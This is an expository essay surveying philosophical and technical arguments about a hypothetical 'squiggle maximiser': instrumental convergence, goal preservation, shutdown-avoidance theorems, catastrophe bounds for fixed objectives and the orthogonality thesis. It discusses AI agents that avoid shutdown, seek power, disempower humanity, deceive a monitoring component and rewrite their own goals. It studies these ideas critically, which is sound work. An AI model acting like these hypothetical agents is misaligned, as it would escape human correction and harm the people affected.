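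Gallow finds that an agent whose desires we know nothing about is more likely to keep those desires than to change them. In his simplest case, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them and then be certain to choose B. The agent may also care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes: keeping them and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting B. If we assign each outcome a value at random from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the highest value goes to an outcome in which the agent keeps its desires.

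Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. The agent can do everything the goal requires for as long as it has the goal, and once it has dropped the goal, it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. Similarly, someone who loses interest in learning Welsh and stops going to lessons needn't have been irrational at any point.

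One reply is that the agent makes its choice before its goal changes. Suppose it can press a button at noon that will rewrite its goal a minute later. At noon it still wants squiggles, and it predicts that pressing the button will lead to a million fewer of them. If it presses the button anyway, it has chosen the worse option by the goal it has at that moment. The person in the Welsh example made no such choice. She would have if, while still eager to learn, she had taken a pill that she knew would destroy her interest.

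A defender of the objection could say that a goal may lapse without any action causing it. That seems right, and the lapse would not be a mistake in reasoning. But an agent that foresees a lapse can take precautions, such as building a second machine with the original goal. If a precaution means making ten fewer squiggles but prevents the loss of a million, an agent that maximises the expected count will take it while it still has the goal.

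The disagreement depends on what having a goal involves. If an agent only has to take the means to whatever it wants at the time, it has no reason to make sure it will want the same thing tomorrow. A goal such as "make squiggles for as long as I want squiggles" would work this way. But a squiggle maximiser's utility function ranks whole histories of the world by their number of squiggles, including histories in which the agent stops wanting squiggles. The timing problem may therefore weaken the claim that every rational agent preserves its goals, but it doesn't affect the prediction about this agent.

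However, the goal doesn't settle every choice. Gallow describes a decision faced by an agent that values each additional paperclip equally. Yesterday, someone who has analysed the agent's program and is never wrong predicted whether it would hand over one clip at the second of two stages, and gave it 100 clips if the prediction was yes. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 clips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose it follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Once it knows the prediction, handing over a clip would only leave it with one fewer, so it would refuse. The predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing.

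An agent that decides by anticipating its own later choices would therefore give up the 90 clips to stay ignorant, hand over one more, and end up with 9. An agent that can commit itself to a plan at the start would give up only the single clip and end up with 99. Both agents count paperclips in the same way, so to predict what an agent will do, we would need to know how it makes decisions as well as what it wants.

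### Instrumental convergence and its critics

In the first example, the eight years of expansion don't depend on what the factories will eventually make, so an agent that wanted staples would build the same factories in the same order. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with many different terminal goals would pursue the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists these instrumental goals as survival, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat most of them as forms of power.

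As Bostrom states the thesis, certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and Gallow also separates them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail.

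Even a squiggle maximiser might not pursue resources that would help it. An agent that has ten years and could increase its number of factories by 10 per cent a year would make more squiggles if given extra factories, but it wouldn't build any. We can calculate whether pursuing resources would increase the total when we know what the agent counts, but the critics are mostly concerned with what we can predict without knowing the goal.

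Gallow models ignorance of an agent's goal by drawing its desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any single decision between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it is as likely to prefer continuing to calculate pi as stopping to turn people into something useful.

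When there are more than two options or several stages, Gallow does find some biases. If the draws come from a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because an act with a nearly certain result has a better chance of being either the best or the worst option. An agent that can commit to a plan is also more likely to choose acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it must take one of 30 prizes, with a new one on offer each day. Only one of the 30 plans takes the first day's prize, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 29 in 30.

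These biases don't amount to a drive for survival or resources. A powerful new agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive, so a preference for leaving less to chance could even give it a reason not to survive. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but at best weakly supports the claim that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

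His model applies very little to squiggle maximisers, because drawing each world's value independently almost never produces a count. An agent that counts squiggles must value a world with a billion and one of them exactly one point more than a world with a billion, but independent draws would make the two values unrelated. Anyone who knows that the goal is a count can ignore the even odds and use the factory arithmetic. The result does weigh against the common use of the squiggle maximiser as a typical example of what an agent with an unknown goal would do.

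Tarsney also studies agents with random goals, but reaches a somewhat more favourable conclusion. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's range in roughly this way, though he admits this is an idealisation. His agents are certain their goals will never change, so his theorems don't cover the timing problem.

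Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/9 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others with 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9.

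A squiggle maximiser is usually closer to the second kind of agent. Suppose the ten outcomes contain 1 squiggle, 1,000, a million and so on up to 10^27. Ruling out the worst outcome gives it an average of about 1.1 × 10^26 squiggles, while making the best one likelier gives it 2.5 × 10^26. The agent cares far more about reaching the top of the range than about avoiding the bottom. Because we know its utility function, Tarsney's incompleteness result doesn't stop us from predicting what it would do.

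Tarsney adds that the trade-offs matter less when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you can bring about whatever you like. He thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and has drawbacks. In the example of the fight, a squiggle maximiser likewise settles for 45 per cent when it is weak but rejects almost any offer when it is nearly sure to win.

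In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says that an action such as acquiring resources promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, so the claim should be that it promotes the goal *rather than* that alternative. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if they do nothing. Doing nothing promotes their goal, but a comparison with doing nothing can't show this, because the two options are the same.

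This leaves two versions of the argument for dangerous convergence. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* makes success more likely, but this is frightening only if those are the agent's only options. A reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be more worrying, but Sharadin denies that doing so promotes most goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

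Gum is a good example partly because the purchase leaves no time to gather resources. Sharadin's claim that the chances are equal is harder to defend when a goal allows more time. Bostrom's argument about capped counts then applies, because an agent can nearly always use more resources to reduce its doubt about whether it has succeeded. By Sharadin's definition, even a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of success counts as promoting the goal. He thinks such reasons would probably be very weak, which may be enough to answer the objection for an agent with other concerns. An agent with a single goal has nothing else to weigh against a weak reason, though acquiring the resources could still put that goal at risk.

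If the count has no cap, the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. An agent that could make 10^27 squiggles with moderate resources and 10^48 with extreme resources has a very strong reason to prefer the extreme amount. Sharadin allows for this, since he says that extreme resources promote goals that require them. He denies only that we have grounds to expect most of a superintelligence's possible goals to require such resources.

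Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise have slightly wrong goals and still care enough about people to leave them in charge.

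In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. For any assignment of rewards to states, if one choice leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour that choice as favour the other. Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

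Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that a simple change to the environment would reverse the prediction. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but he thinks it abandons the method of counting possibilities that produced the original result.

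Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. An AI's training might also make some sets of values much more likely than others.

These objections don't change what a squiggle maximiser would do. It would never choose Dreamland over a factory, because Dreamland contains no squiggles, and we can work this out without shuffling anything. It also meets an extreme version of a condition that Thorstad calls *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some goal so much that a feasible amount of success outweighs human disempowerment. For this agent, one extra squiggle is enough. But we defined its goal to be indifferent to human disempowerment, so we can't use the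 example to answer Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown that a wide range of AI systems would be like this.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

Goals less pointless than making squiggles can raise the same worry. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider any objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make such an objective safe.

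In this model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a score from −1 to 1. The designer also fixes a proxy in advance, which is a second way of scoring outcomes. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. It gets information from the designer only through the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues count an expected true score as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true score from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot running on random, untrained software would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the best expected true score from a capable agent whose objective contains no information about those preferences. They argue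 informally that this is much lower, close to zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective.

A squiggle count chosen without regard to human preferences is one of these uninformed objectives, provided there is a largest possible count, since the model requires the proxy to have a highest-scoring outcome. Its expected true score can't exceed the primordial value, because that is the best any uninformed objective can do. The catastrophic result for squiggles therefore follows from the definitions and the assumed gap between the baselines. The theorem is informative about objectives that contain *some* information about what people want.

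It makes two main assumptions. First, the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Second, the range of results that the agent could bring about is independent of which outcomes the designer likes. Under these assumptions, if the agent's expected true score reaches the safety threshold V†, the information I that the proxy contains about the true preferences must satisfy

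I ≥ D(V†, v) / p.

Here v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true score behind it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and v, respectively. For each outcome, we take the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing it about in each possible environment, and average these chances over the environments. The highest average for any outcome is p.

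Roughly, D measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p matters because the designer can't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the designer has to identify about a million of them to have a good chance that at least one is.

The theorem doesn't show that the amount of information is impractically large. Suppose V† is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures would make the task hopeless, but they are illustrations rather than measurements.

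The assumption that scores are independent is also unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. People who learn that one fatal accident is bad can infer that a slightly different one is bad too. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true score, but the groups' scores are independent. The bound keeps the same form, with p now measuring the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that p may stay very small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a preference such as "nobody should die" applies across a vast number of groups at once, and neither theorem covers such preferences.

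The results also depend on the objective staying fixed. A designer who watches the agent and corrects the proxy along the way might need to specify far less at the start. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it, though it might behave as if it were.

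A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. It applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The agent is now penalised for moving away from those policies. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem gives no method for finding either, and it doesn't guarantee this result for a squiggle count.

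## What the orthogonality thesis says about such agents

All of these predictions assume that an agent could be extremely capable and still want nothing but squiggles. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that such an agent is possible. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a mind that could outwit the whole human race to notice that squiggles are pointless and pursue something better.

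### Bostrom's thesis and its caveats

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a kind of artificial agent that could exist.

The repeated "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple machine couldn't have a very complicated goal, because an agent needs enough memory to store its goal and enough processing power to use it in decisions. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) adds goals so complex that an agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down. None of these exceptions covers a squiggle maximiser, whose goal is short and doesn't refer to intelligence.

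Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates how narrow this is with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would book an agonising operation for Tuesday rather than a mild one for Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the pain just as much when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man's planning could still be faultless. Bostrom prefers the narrow sense because he wants to know what a machine would do, and a system could fail every philosophical standard of rationality and still be powerful enough to change the world.

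The thesis could still be false under this definition, because perhaps only minds with certain goals can learn to predict and plan well. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks a critic of the thesis would have to show this. Arguing that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning isn't enough, because moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal.

### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

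People often cite the thesis in support of much more than Bostrom claims. There are three separate claims somebody might make about a highly intelligent squiggle maximiser:

- The *possibility claim* is that such an agent could exist.
- The *equal-difficulty claim* is that building one would be no harder than building another agent of the same ability.
- The *likelihood claim* is that somebody will probably build one, on purpose or by accident.

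A few novels have been written without the letter e, so it is possible, but it is much harder than writing an ordinary novel. A novel about a vet named Philippa Thrupp is no harder to write than one about any other vet, but the next book you open is unlikely to be about her.

Bostrom's thesis is only the possibility claim. He notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even if we knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That statement would partly support the equal-difficulty claim, but it doesn't follow from the thesis, and he offers little argument for it.

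Armstrong defends a more careful version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He makes a weaker claim about agents that people could build, which is that if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, there would be very few restrictions on their goals. This leaves open how much harder some goals would be to build in than others. Armstrong also expects the first AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, and these teams will probably aim for a small range of the possible goals. He therefore thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

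*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for almost any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is *some* environment in which an agent could have both. The strong form says that an agent could have both in *every* environment. The strong form would be false if, for example, powerful rivals could always make an intelligent squiggle maximiser give up its goal. Both forms are about what is possible, so neither gives any reason to expect a squiggle maximiser.

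### Wiring a prediction to an action

Yudkowsky's argument for the possibility claim starts from two factual questions he described to Harris: how many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a great many. A person could answer both equally well whether or not they liked paperclips. If a machine can answer them, its builders only have to connect the second answer to its motors so that it carries out that policy.

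Suppose a planner predicts the results of two ways to use a steelworks. One would yield 40,000 hospital beds and 2 million paperclips, and the other 500 beds and 900 million paperclips. An agent that maximises beds chooses the first, while one that maximises paperclips chooses the second. Both agents need the same knowledge of steel, markets and machinery to make the predictions, and differ only in which number they maximise.

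If this works, it supports the equal-difficulty claim as well. Prediction and search would account for nearly all of the cost of building either agent, and the part that says what to count would be cheap to replace. (An agent would also learn short cuts specific to its goal, but a paperclip maker's short cuts are unlikely to be harder to learn than a bed maker's.)

Armstrong has a similar argument about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if somebody made a certain decision. An AI of merely human ability whose goal is to make squiggles could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then pick the one that produces the most. Together, the two would form a superintelligence with the goal of making squiggles. Anyone who thinks that such a superintelligence is impossible must therefore think that Oracles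 are impossible too. That position is hard to defend, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own plans. The critic would have to believe that this ability disappears when somebody tries to use it for a goal like making squiggles.

The weaker AI would also have to ask the Oracle for plans. If it asked only about options it had thought of itself, it would be like a chess beginner who can ask a champion about any move but never thinks of the good ones. More importantly, the argument assumes that the Oracle would answer honestly however its answers would be used. Someone who thinks that every superintelligence would be moral could reply that the Oracle would refuse to help. Armstrong's argument makes that position look harder to defend, but doesn't refute it.

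Both arguments also assume that the machine can report a number of squiggles. A system can predict its own inputs very well without containing any such number in a form that its builders could find, which is the difficulty with AIXI and diamonds. An Oracle that answers questions in words has the same problem, because its answers about squiggles will be accurate only if something has already tied the word "squiggle" to the right things in its world model, including in strange futures that nobody considered when choosing the word.

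Armstrong argues that a designer can pair any *measurable* goal with a reward signal and give it to AIXI, and says in a footnote that he will ignore the difficulties of measuring a goal. The resulting agent is therefore an ideal maximiser of the reward signal, and may prefer seizing control of that signal to making squiggles.

This matters less for the possibility claim, which requires only that some possible design has the right connection, whether or not anybody could find it. Human minds already contain connections of this kind. For example, a stamp collector is upset to learn that her best stamps are forgeries, even though they look the same as before, so she wants real stamps rather than the experience of seeing them.

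Whether the equal-difficulty claim holds depends on which agent the squiggle maximiser is compared with. Any agent whose goal concerns things outside it needs a similar connection, and happy people are presumably harder to locate in a world model than squiggles. But an agent whose only goal is a high reward signal doesn't need the connection, so a squiggle maximiser may well be harder to build than that agent.

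### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins his main argument by trying to show that a superintelligence with nearly any goal could exist in our universe. AIXI can't exist here because it needs unlimited computing power, but we can imagine an agent with that power that wants squiggles and tries to design a machine that could exist here and would want them too. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself could never exist.

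A critic who denies this has to accept some surprising consequences. A human society that spent a million years trying to design an efficient squiggle maker would have to fail, and no pattern of rewards or course of evolution could produce one. Because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm, he adds that a rich and highly motivated human society would be unable to pursue the goal effectively itself. This last consequence is the hardest to believe, because if a powerful being threatened to destroy us unless we made as many squiggles as we could, we would presumably become very good at it.

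In that example, though, squiggles would be an instrumental goal, and we would stop making them once the threat was gone. Armstrong can count making them as a goal because, on his loose test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. The example shows that great intelligence can be used to make squiggles, but not that an intelligent agent could want them for their own sake.

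Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human ability, assuming people can build them. Human goals vary enormously, and Armstrong thinks we could build an AI with any goal that even one person has ever had. He then suggests ways to give an AI goals that no person has had. Someone could copy the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative. Another way is to build a machine whose two parts act like a gunman and the person he threatens. One part cares above all about its own survival, while a simpler part measures progress towards the goal and punishes the first part if there isn't enough. This again requires a reliable measurement, since the first part would gain by deceiving the second.

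Finally, Armstrong considers superintelligent AIs, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable because the process that produces them might be unable to give them certain goals. He distinguishes two views his opponents could take. *Convergence* is the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals, perhaps the morally correct ones. *Incompleteness* is the view that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have.

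His objection to convergence is that the designers would resist it. If they wanted a machine with a certain goal and suspected that greater intelligence would change that goal, they would do everything they could to prevent the change. A machine improving itself would do the same. Convergence requires all of them to fail, even those who expected the change. Designers do often fail to produce the goal they want, but this isn't enough to establish convergence, because their mistakes might lead to a wider variety of goals.

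Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to contradict the thesis. But a critic who uses incompleteness against the squiggle maximiser must also explain why squiggles would be among the unreachable goals, which is hard because the goal is simple. Even for superintelligences, Armstrong says only that the arguments make the thesis more probable.

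### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a squiggle maximiser could learn that squiggles are worthless and carry on making them, because it could gain that belief without gaining a desire to stop.

Bostrom thinks Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate supports the thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire for squiggles strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

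The best-known objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks. A superintelligence would know calculus and that no bachelors are married. If it is also true that happiness is worth pursuing and squiggles aren't, it seems arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligence would miss only that truth. Critics who argue this way usually add that a fully rational agent would act on this truth if it saw it. If they are right, the possibility claim is false, at least for agents intelligent enough to discover the moral truths.

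Dung sets out the argument's assumptions, drawing on an earlier statement of it by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Moral truths must exist, a superintelligence must be able to know them, and *moral internalism* must be true. The argument needs a strong form of internalism, which holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it.

Both views are common among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is). In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically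 rational, or that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A squiggle maximiser may not be psychologically normal, and even if it were slightly reluctant to kill people, an overwhelming desire for squiggles would outweigh that reluctance.

In his main reply, Dung grants strong internalism. He imagines a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice, but has no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist usually accepts that such a person could exist, but says that the professor is only using moral words without making genuine moral judgements. She can say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Internalism affects how we describe this machine but doesn't make it impossible, which Dung calls "not comforting".

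A realist might answer that the professor is missing a fact. On this view, seeing that pain is bad is like seeing that a proof works, and anyone who isn't moved by pain's badness hasn't fully understood it. A superintelligence that surpassed us in every kind of understanding would then have to be moved. Dung's reply doesn't rule this out, but it shows that internalism alone is not enough to refute the orthogonality thesis. The critic also has to argue that a mind without this understanding would be worse at predicting and planning. Otherwise, as Bostrom says, an agent could lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths and still be superintelligent in his sense.

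To predict people's behaviour, a machine would need to know only what they *believe* is right, just as an atheist can predict which of her neighbours will be in church on Sunday without believing in God. This is an objection to one such argument, which says that a machine would have to predict people to defeat them, and would have to understand morality to predict them.

Some moral realists accept the thesis anyway. Careful reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but wanting as many squiggles as possible isn't contradictory. A squiggle maximiser could therefore reason perfectly and never arrive at the moral truth, because it started with the wrong values.

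Even if the objection succeeded, people might not be safe. Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the moral truth might be that only pleasure matters, in which case a superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn us into hedonium.

Dung also considers a more modest objection, drawn from the philosopher Peter Railton. Learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and Railton thinks cognitive deficits in psychopaths suggest that they do. If so, machines that became very intelligent would usually become moral too. This would count against the likelihood claim, and perhaps the equal-difficulty claim, but an immoral superintelligence could still exist. Dung again replies that being able to reason about morality is different from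 caring about it.

People often reconsider their deepest goals, which raises the question of why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody abandons through reasoning. He also allows that intelligence and goals may be more closely connected in humans than in machines.

### Whether the argument uses two senses of intelligence

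Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as Bostrom means it but object to its use in an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, from *general intelligence*, which is like ours but greater, to *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal.

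They argue that neither meaning of "intelligence" works in both premises. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not reflect on its goals, but then it isn't clear why it would be dangerous. A program that plays the board game Go can beat every human, but it has never acted outside the game.

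Those who fear AI expect a vastly improved version of this Go program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. If the program can reason about being turned off, they see no reason why it could not also question how important winning is.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its goal and see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal must have been something like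 making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. Greater intelligence makes it harder, for example, to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go machine can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins, the thought is false, and the machine is right to reject it.

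Müller and Cannon would probably not accept this translation, because they mean that killing everyone is *bad*, however it affects the number of wins. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning fails if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. In that case, his answer to Lindenfors would be partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable goal of making paperclips. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

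There is a reason for the line between the two thoughts about Go, however. A machine whose world model contains only a board can't predict anything about power switches. Once the model includes the switch, the machine can predict that it will win no games while switched off. This prediction changes which plan looks best, and the machine can make it without reflecting on its goal. The thought that some things matter more than Go doesn't change the predicted number of wins under any plan, so a machine that chooses plans by that number could have the thought and still choose the same plan.

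If Müller and Cannon are right, their objection defeats an argument that AI is dangerous, but it does not refute the possibility claim in Bostrom's sense. It threatens that claim only if general intelligence must include a willingness to give up bad goals, and to show that, they would have to win the dispute about moral truth and motivation.

### Agents that would rewrite their own goals

Miller and colleagues raise a different problem, which needs no assumptions about morality. A squiggle maximiser would accept a new goal if doing so led to enough squiggles. They argue that dealing with other agents could give it a reason to accept one, if those agents can see at least part of its utility function.

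For example, suppose two agents have to divide $100 and will get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them has visibly rewritten itself to prefer nothing to any share below $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both have done this, both get nothing. Similarly, a weak paperclip maximiser whose programmers don't trust its promises could actually change its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

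The oddest example is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It openly changes its goal so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as its original goal required.

A series of such changes could leave an agent working against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both objects equally, at half a point each. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and demands that they adopt its goal. If they fight, they expect 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, which is worth 100 points. If they give in, they expect no paperclips and 1,000 thumbtacks, which is worth 500. They give in, and the former paperclip maximiser works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented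 this by making its first change on condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal, though its ally might then have trusted it less.

Competition could push this further. Suppose many equally advanced agents are fighting for scarce resources, and they prefer allies that care more about their allies. Each agent then gains an advantage by giving slightly more weight to being a good ally and slightly less to its original goal, and an agent that refuses will die. Miller and colleagues argue that, unless the agents can agree to limit the competition, the survivors will all have almost the same utility function and hardly care about paperclips any more.

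If this is right, it defeats the strong form of the thesis, because in some environments a highly intelligent squiggle maximiser couldn't keep its goal for long. The weak form survives. Miller and colleagues say that an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have no reason to change, and that the full thesis applies to it. Armstrong's version survives too, since he claims only that certain agents could exist, not that their goals would last. The argument gives a reason to expect fewer squiggle maximisers in a crowded universe than in an empty one. But this is little comfort, because the process favours whatever goals help agents to compete, and those goals may include no concern for humans either.

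### Whether intelligence brings its own values

In *The evolutionary origin of values*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen attacks the separation between knowledge and goals directly.

Heylighen (2026) argues that in living things the two evolved together, because both helped organisms survive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both an unpleasant experience and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities rather than recording a neutral picture of the world. Values therefore act as filters for what is relevant to an organism.

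He thinks that any real intelligence needs such filters because of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities, and a paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle to its plans would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and so on without end. If the frame problem prevents an agent with a single fixed goal from becoming highly intelligent, the possibility claim is false for any machine that could physically exist.

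Heylighen's own example suggests otherwise. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining anything like 10^88 sequences. They estimate how promising a position is and ignore most of the moves that look bad. These estimates are values of a sort, but they serve the single goal of winning. A squiggle maximiser could likewise learn that the price of iron matters to its plans and that the rules of cricket usually don't, and it only has to choose the best of the plans it has considered. Heylighen replies that such short cuts tend to work only in one domain, and the world is indeed much less orderly than a chessboard. But an agent that wanted people to flourish would have just as many facts to sort through, including those about termites and sunspots. The frame problem therefore makes every ambitious goal hard to pursue, not just worthless ones.

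His argument about *language models*, AI systems trained to continue human writing, is more limited. He says they avoid the frame problem by choosing continuations that are plausible given what people have written, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If one were asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, there is zero chance that it would suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the thesis doesn't apply to them.

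Zero is surely too low, since human writing includes plenty of villains, and a model that can write a convincing one must have learned something about how to pursue bad ends. Heylighen himself says that these systems need safeguards against users who ask for bomb instructions or blackmail notes. That would be hard to explain if a model couldn't acquire knowledge without also acquiring decent values. If his account is broadly right, though, a squiggle maximiser is harder to produce this way than an agent with roughly human concerns. That would count against the equal-difficulty and likelihood claims for language models, but not against the possibility claim, because somebody could build a different kind of machine.

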